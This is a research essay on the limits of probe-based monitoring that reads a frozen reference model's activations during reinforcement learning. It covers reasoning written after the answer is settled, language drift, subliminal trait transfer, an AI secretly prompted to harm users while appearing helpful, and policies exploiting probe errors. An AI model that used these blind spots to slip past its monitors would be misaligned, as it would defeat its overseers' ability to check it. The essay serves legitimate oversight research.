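How much a second probe catches depends on whether its errors are independent of the reward probe's. Suppose the reward probe misses 10% of false claims, and training removes every kind of false claim except those. A second probe that also misses 10% will catch 90 of every 100 remaining false claims if its errors are independent, but none if it misses the same claims. The four hallucination probes were all trained on the same model's activations and the same grader's labels, so another probe built that way would be a poor choice for the final check.

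## Changes in the policy that the frozen model can miss

A second probe helps only where its errors differ from the first one's, and all probes on the frozen model share that model's limits. They miss whatever the policy doesn't put into the text and whatever the frozen model can't detect in it. They can also fail together when the text no longer resembles their training data. Six kinds of change in the policy can cause such failures, and each needs its own test.

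### The same words for different reasons

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer. One policy may need those steps to reach its answer, while another has already computed its answer before writing the same steps. The frozen model gives both the same score because the score depends only on the text. Using that score to judge the policy assumes that the policy produced the text by the same kind of computation as the reference model, and that assumption fails here.

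Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. The first used a probe on the model's own activations up to the cut. The second, forced answering, made the model answer immediately. The third used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text and named an answer only if the text suggested one.

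On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given one answer a probability above 90% from the first step.

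Boppana and colleagues didn't run the same words through a different model, but on easy questions a frozen reader could probably recover a lot. It receives the question too, and if it knows the answer, its activations may contain that answer before any reasoning begins. The monitor's slowness is no evidence against this, because it was instructed not to solve the question. The words also give a partial clue to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, that confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that, and these responses had fewer than half as many reversals and second thoughts per step as the others.

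When a frozen model processes the policy's reasoning, its activations reflect its own answer rather than the policy's. Parekh and Goyal's method uses a frozen model to find reasoning that continues after the answer is settled, so a difference in knowledge between the two models can cause errors. A frozen model with less relevant knowledge than the policy will appear undecided after the policy has settled on an answer, while one with more will appear settled when the policy still needs the steps.

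The type of probe also matters. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe, which weighs many tokens, predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy. A linear probe was 32% accurate, and guessing would give about 25%. A probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that the attention probe reads the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself. That control is weak, because no probe trained on random labels could predict real answers to new questions. A better control would be to train the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same text.

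Forced answering can expose a change that the frozen model misses. A developer can stop the policy and the reference model at the same early point and make both answer. If the policy already gives its final answer and the reference model gives a different one, the policy had probably settled on an answer that the reference model's activations would not show.

### Facts and skills learned after the freeze

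Suppose the reference model's training text ends in June, when Tom Beck is mayor of a small town. The town elects Ana Ruiz to replace him in September, and the policy's later training includes the news. In October, probes for falsehood might give these invented scores.

| Claim | Status in October | Frozen reading | Live reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Ruiz is the mayor" | True | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Tom Beck is the mayor" | Out of date | 0.1 | 0.7 |

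If the reward is 1 minus the frozen score, the true claim gets 0.2 and the outdated one 0.9, so training pushes the policy back towards what was true in June. The probe is working, but the reference model doesn't represent the new claim as true. The same problem arises with skills, for instance when the policy has learned a valid proof method that the reference model can't follow.

The best evidence comes from experiments that teach models false facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents asserting such facts, then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. The probes placed the implanted claims closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. The reference model's weights stay frozen, so its activations can't reflect this change in how the policy represents the claims.

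The same probes gave similar results when the false claims appeared only in the prompt, which suggests an easy test for a knowledge gap. The developer places a trusted news report before the response and runs the reference model again. If the flag on Ana Ruiz disappears, the reference model probably just lacked the news. A false report could clear the flag equally well, so the test depends on the report being accurate.

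Further training can change how a model treats such a report. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning that makes a model treat any fact inside a marked part of its prompt much like something it learned in pretraining. On some tests, the method worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but it fell short on others. A policy trained this way could represent a claim differently from its reference model given the same prompt.

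A dated test set would show how serious the gap in the frozen model's knowledge is. It needs statements that became true after the model was frozen, statements that stopped being true, and statements whose truth didn't change. If errors in reading the frozen model's activations are concentrated in the first two groups, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

### When the policy's language drifts

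In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer, and the reasoning before it gets no direct reward. The policy's words can then change meaning without lowering the reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in which a small Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A reference model would interpret such words in their ordinary sense, so it could misread the trace that the probe depends on.

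Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as its average divergence from human language P:

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

where E averages over prompts x. They prove that a reward for correct answers alone puts no upper limit on this drift, while supervised fine-tuning does. They also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach.

These theorems show what training permits, which may be far from what it does. Their measure of drift also counts changes that don't affect the language. Suppose people get a sum wrong 10% of the time. A model that makes the same mistake once in a thousand tries has a drift of about 0.37 nats, and a model that makes it once in a million tries has a drift of about 1.06 nats. The drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge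 that the drift in their theorem about reward can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift.

Their experiments are more useful for judging a frozen reader. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, with five runs of each method per model. Three other models then guessed each trained model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. The legibility difference in the table is the area between the curves of guessing success for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A negative value means that the three readers guessed less accurately after reinforcement learning.

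| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. They attribute the Qwen result to what the model had to learn. Roughly two-thirds of its gain came from stopping after it answered instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language drifted as they did. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, since they tested only three models on one set of problems.

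Other runs of the same model, trained in the same way, also served as readers. For Llama and Gemma, these readers again followed the text less well after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each run changed in its own way. Sharing an origin with the policy may therefore not be enough for a reference model to interpret it. But none of the readers was an earlier checkpoint of the model it read, and the experiments tested the readers' guesses, not their activations.

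These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their text was much more readable than the strangest reasoning from leading models. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work in which removing the illegible parts of such reasoning considerably reduced performance, so those models were apparently using text that people couldn't read.

The guessing test works as a check during training. At each checkpoint, the reference model and the policy both predict the policy's answer from the same partial reasoning. If the reference model's predictions become less accurate while the policy's don't, the policy's language is probably moving away from what the reference model can interpret.

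### Traces in unrelated text

A trait can also leave traces in text that looks ordinary, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the usual set-up, in which a prompt makes a teacher model obsessed with cats and the teacher continues lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same model, as a policy and its reference model do.

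So the lists contain something that can give a copy of the original model the trait. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), this usually takes training on tens of thousands of examples. A frozen model processes each text once, and its weights don't change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives evidence that most of the signal is in a few rare tokens, where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently.

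Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave small Gemma and Llama teacher models a favourite animal, either by prompting them or by adding an animal direction to their activations. They then looked for this trait in the original model's activations as it processed 512 lists from a teacher modified with an animal direction and 512 from an ordinary copy. The average difference in activations between the two sets had no correlation with the animal direction, and adding that difference to the model produced no coherent change in its favourite animal.

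The gradients, which show how training on the lists would push the activations, pointed partly towards the animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. There was no sign of the animal in the gradients when the teacher had been given its preference through a prompt.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result for activations. The researchers averaged an untrained model's activations over innocent-looking training data and added the average back to the model while it answered questions. For data with a hidden bias towards pandas, this raised the share of answers naming pandas from 13% to 26%, and training on the data raised it to 30%. For a bias towards New York City, however, the method predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but training cut the share to 3%. The researchers tried adding the average at several strengths and reported the best result, so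 their results are weak evidence that activations reveal a trait nobody suspects.

Output probabilities have given much stronger results. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B text that its post-trained version had written under a hidden prompt. Before the text x stood a short description of the assistant, such as one that loves owls (A) or one that loves trains (B). The score was

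log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

For one list of numbers, this separated owl-lovers from train-lovers with an AUC of 0.62. Adding up the results over 30 lists raised the AUC to 0.96, about what we would expect from 30 independent weak clues. In a more worrying case, the prompt gave the model a secret wish to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. Given sets of 30 ordinary-looking answers, the base model distinguished sets written with this prompt from sets written without it with an AUC of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly.

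An earlier checkpoint can therefore respond to traces that careful readers miss, at least when someone names the suspected trait and supplies enough text. But Amram put the hidden wish in a prompt rather than training it into the model, and also cites audits that largely failed on a model trained to have a secret loyalty. A description that mentioned a hidden intention without specifying it also picked out the owl-lovers, who had none, so it mostly detected that the writer had a special prompt.

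It is not known whether a probe on the reference model's activations could detect such traces. Hadley and Gultepe tested averages and known animal directions, but did not train a classifier to recognise the teacher's lists. To train one, a developer would need text from a policy already known to have the trait. It is also unclear how common the effect is in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found it only under low-rank training, a method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

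### Text unlike the probe's training data

A probe can also fail on text unlike its training data, even when the reference model represents that text accurately. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested detectors on RAGTruth, which contains model responses to three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers, 46% of its summaries, and 86% of its data-to-prose responses.

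A rule that flagged every data-to-prose response had an AUC of 0.71. Three published detectors that use a model's internals scored between 0.70 and 0.75, so much of their apparent success may have come from identifying which task a response came from. Suppose 80 of 100 responses to task A and 20 of 100 responses to task B are false. Flagging every response to task A would flag 80% of the false responses and 20% of the true ones, for an AUC of 0.8, even though the rule does no better than guessing within either task.

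Detectors trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, another set of questions. These detectors included linear probes that had scored about 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about truth probes tested on altered versions of the same statements.

Freezing the reference model gives no protection here, because the probe stays the same while the policy's text changes. The collapse on SQuAD may be close to a worst case, since the switch to SQuAD is more abrupt than the gradual change in a policy's writing, and Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on text from other models. But a reward also pushes the text towards the probe's mistakes, as it did when PROPEL's policy kept writing sorting puzzles. A developer who rechecks the probe on recent responses should calculate the AUC separately for each task, since the overall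 AUC can be good even when the probe is useless within individual tasks.

### Behaviour that the sampled prompts don't bring out

Some behaviour appears only after particular prompts. If a developer tries none of them, the sample contains no text that the behaviour produced, so a better probe or a larger reference model wouldn't help. Two policies that differ only on untried prompts write the same responses to the tried ones, so they get the same scores from the frozen model.

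If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears on average once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300,000 prompts. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If the test set leaves out the kind of prompt that triggers the behaviour, the chance of seeing it is zero, however many prompts are sampled.

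Even a change in the instructions at the start of a conversation can hide a trait from a developer testing the model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which subliminally learned traits disappeared when these instructions differed between training and testing.

A live reading has an advantage here because a disposition may change the policy's activations even when it doesn't show in the words. Blank and colleagues studied a student model that had secretly learned to favour an animal, a preference that shows only when someone asks about animals. They compared the student with the original model on 1,024 prompts about number sequences. The average difference between their activations formed a direction that reflected the preference, even though the prompts weren't about animals. Adding this direction to the original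 model made that model favour the animal, and undoing the change in the student removed more than half of its preference.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to models trained on false facts about subjects such as baking and Roman concrete. The method requires the reference model, but uses it only for comparison with the policy.

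Egan and colleagues compared weights instead. They trained several students of the same teacher on different tasks and looked for the weight change that all the students shared. When they exaggerated that change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

These successes involve preferences that seem to affect the model all the time. Egan and colleagues leave open whether their method would find a trait that stays inactive until a trigger appears. For such traits, the practical approach is still to try more, and more varied, prompts.

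### Comparing three readings

A developer who suspects one of these changes can score the same responses in three ways: with the old probe on the frozen model's activations, with the old probe on the policy's activations, and with a new probe trained on the policy's activations and recent labels. Each method needs its own threshold for turning scores into yes-or-no results. The thresholds should be set on the same labelled examples, because otherwise a general shift in scores would look like disagreement.

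| Pattern | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | The old probe still works on this text, in both models | The three share an error; the policy had different reasons for its words; the behaviour needs other prompts |
| Only the frozen reading differs | The policy represents the text differently from the reference model | It may have learned a fact, absorbed a falsehood, or changed how it uses words |
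| Only the old probe on the policy differs | The policy's direction has moved, and the old probe no longer fits | The policy absorbed a falsehood that the old probe scores as true and the new one still detects |
| Only the new probe differs | The old probe fails on the policy's new kind of text | The new probe learned a shortcut in the recent labels, or reads something that training added |

The new mayor example fits the second row. An implanted falsehood could fit the second or the third, depending on how the developer trained the new probe. In *Believe It or Not*, probes trained on general knowledge scored implanted falsehoods as true, but probes trained on a harder mix of statements still distinguished most of them from true statements.

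A single disagreement may be noise, so it helps to count how often each pattern of disagreement occurs. Suppose only the frozen reading differs on 70 of 1,000 responses, and 50 of those concern events after the freeze. The frozen model's missing knowledge then explains most of these disagreements. If 40 of the 50 claims are true and 10 are false, the policy has mostly learned accurate news but has also picked up some errors.

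The new probe has both new labels and new activations, so either could explain a difference in performance from the old one. To separate the two effects, the developer can train a third probe on the reference model's activations with the same recent labels. If the third probe does as well as the new one, the old probe was out of date and the policy's activations added little. This comparison should include responses to questions that the policy and the reference model would answer differently, because ordinary samples show little of the difference between them.

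*Not One Belief* (2026) repeats the warning that a probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. A new probe should therefore beat a text-only baseline trained on the same labels. Testing the probe on responses from a task left out of its training data shows whether it learned a shortcut.

When all three agree, we can be more confident about the text, but we learn little about the policy's reasons for producing it. Finding those reasons still requires a deletion test on the policy itself.
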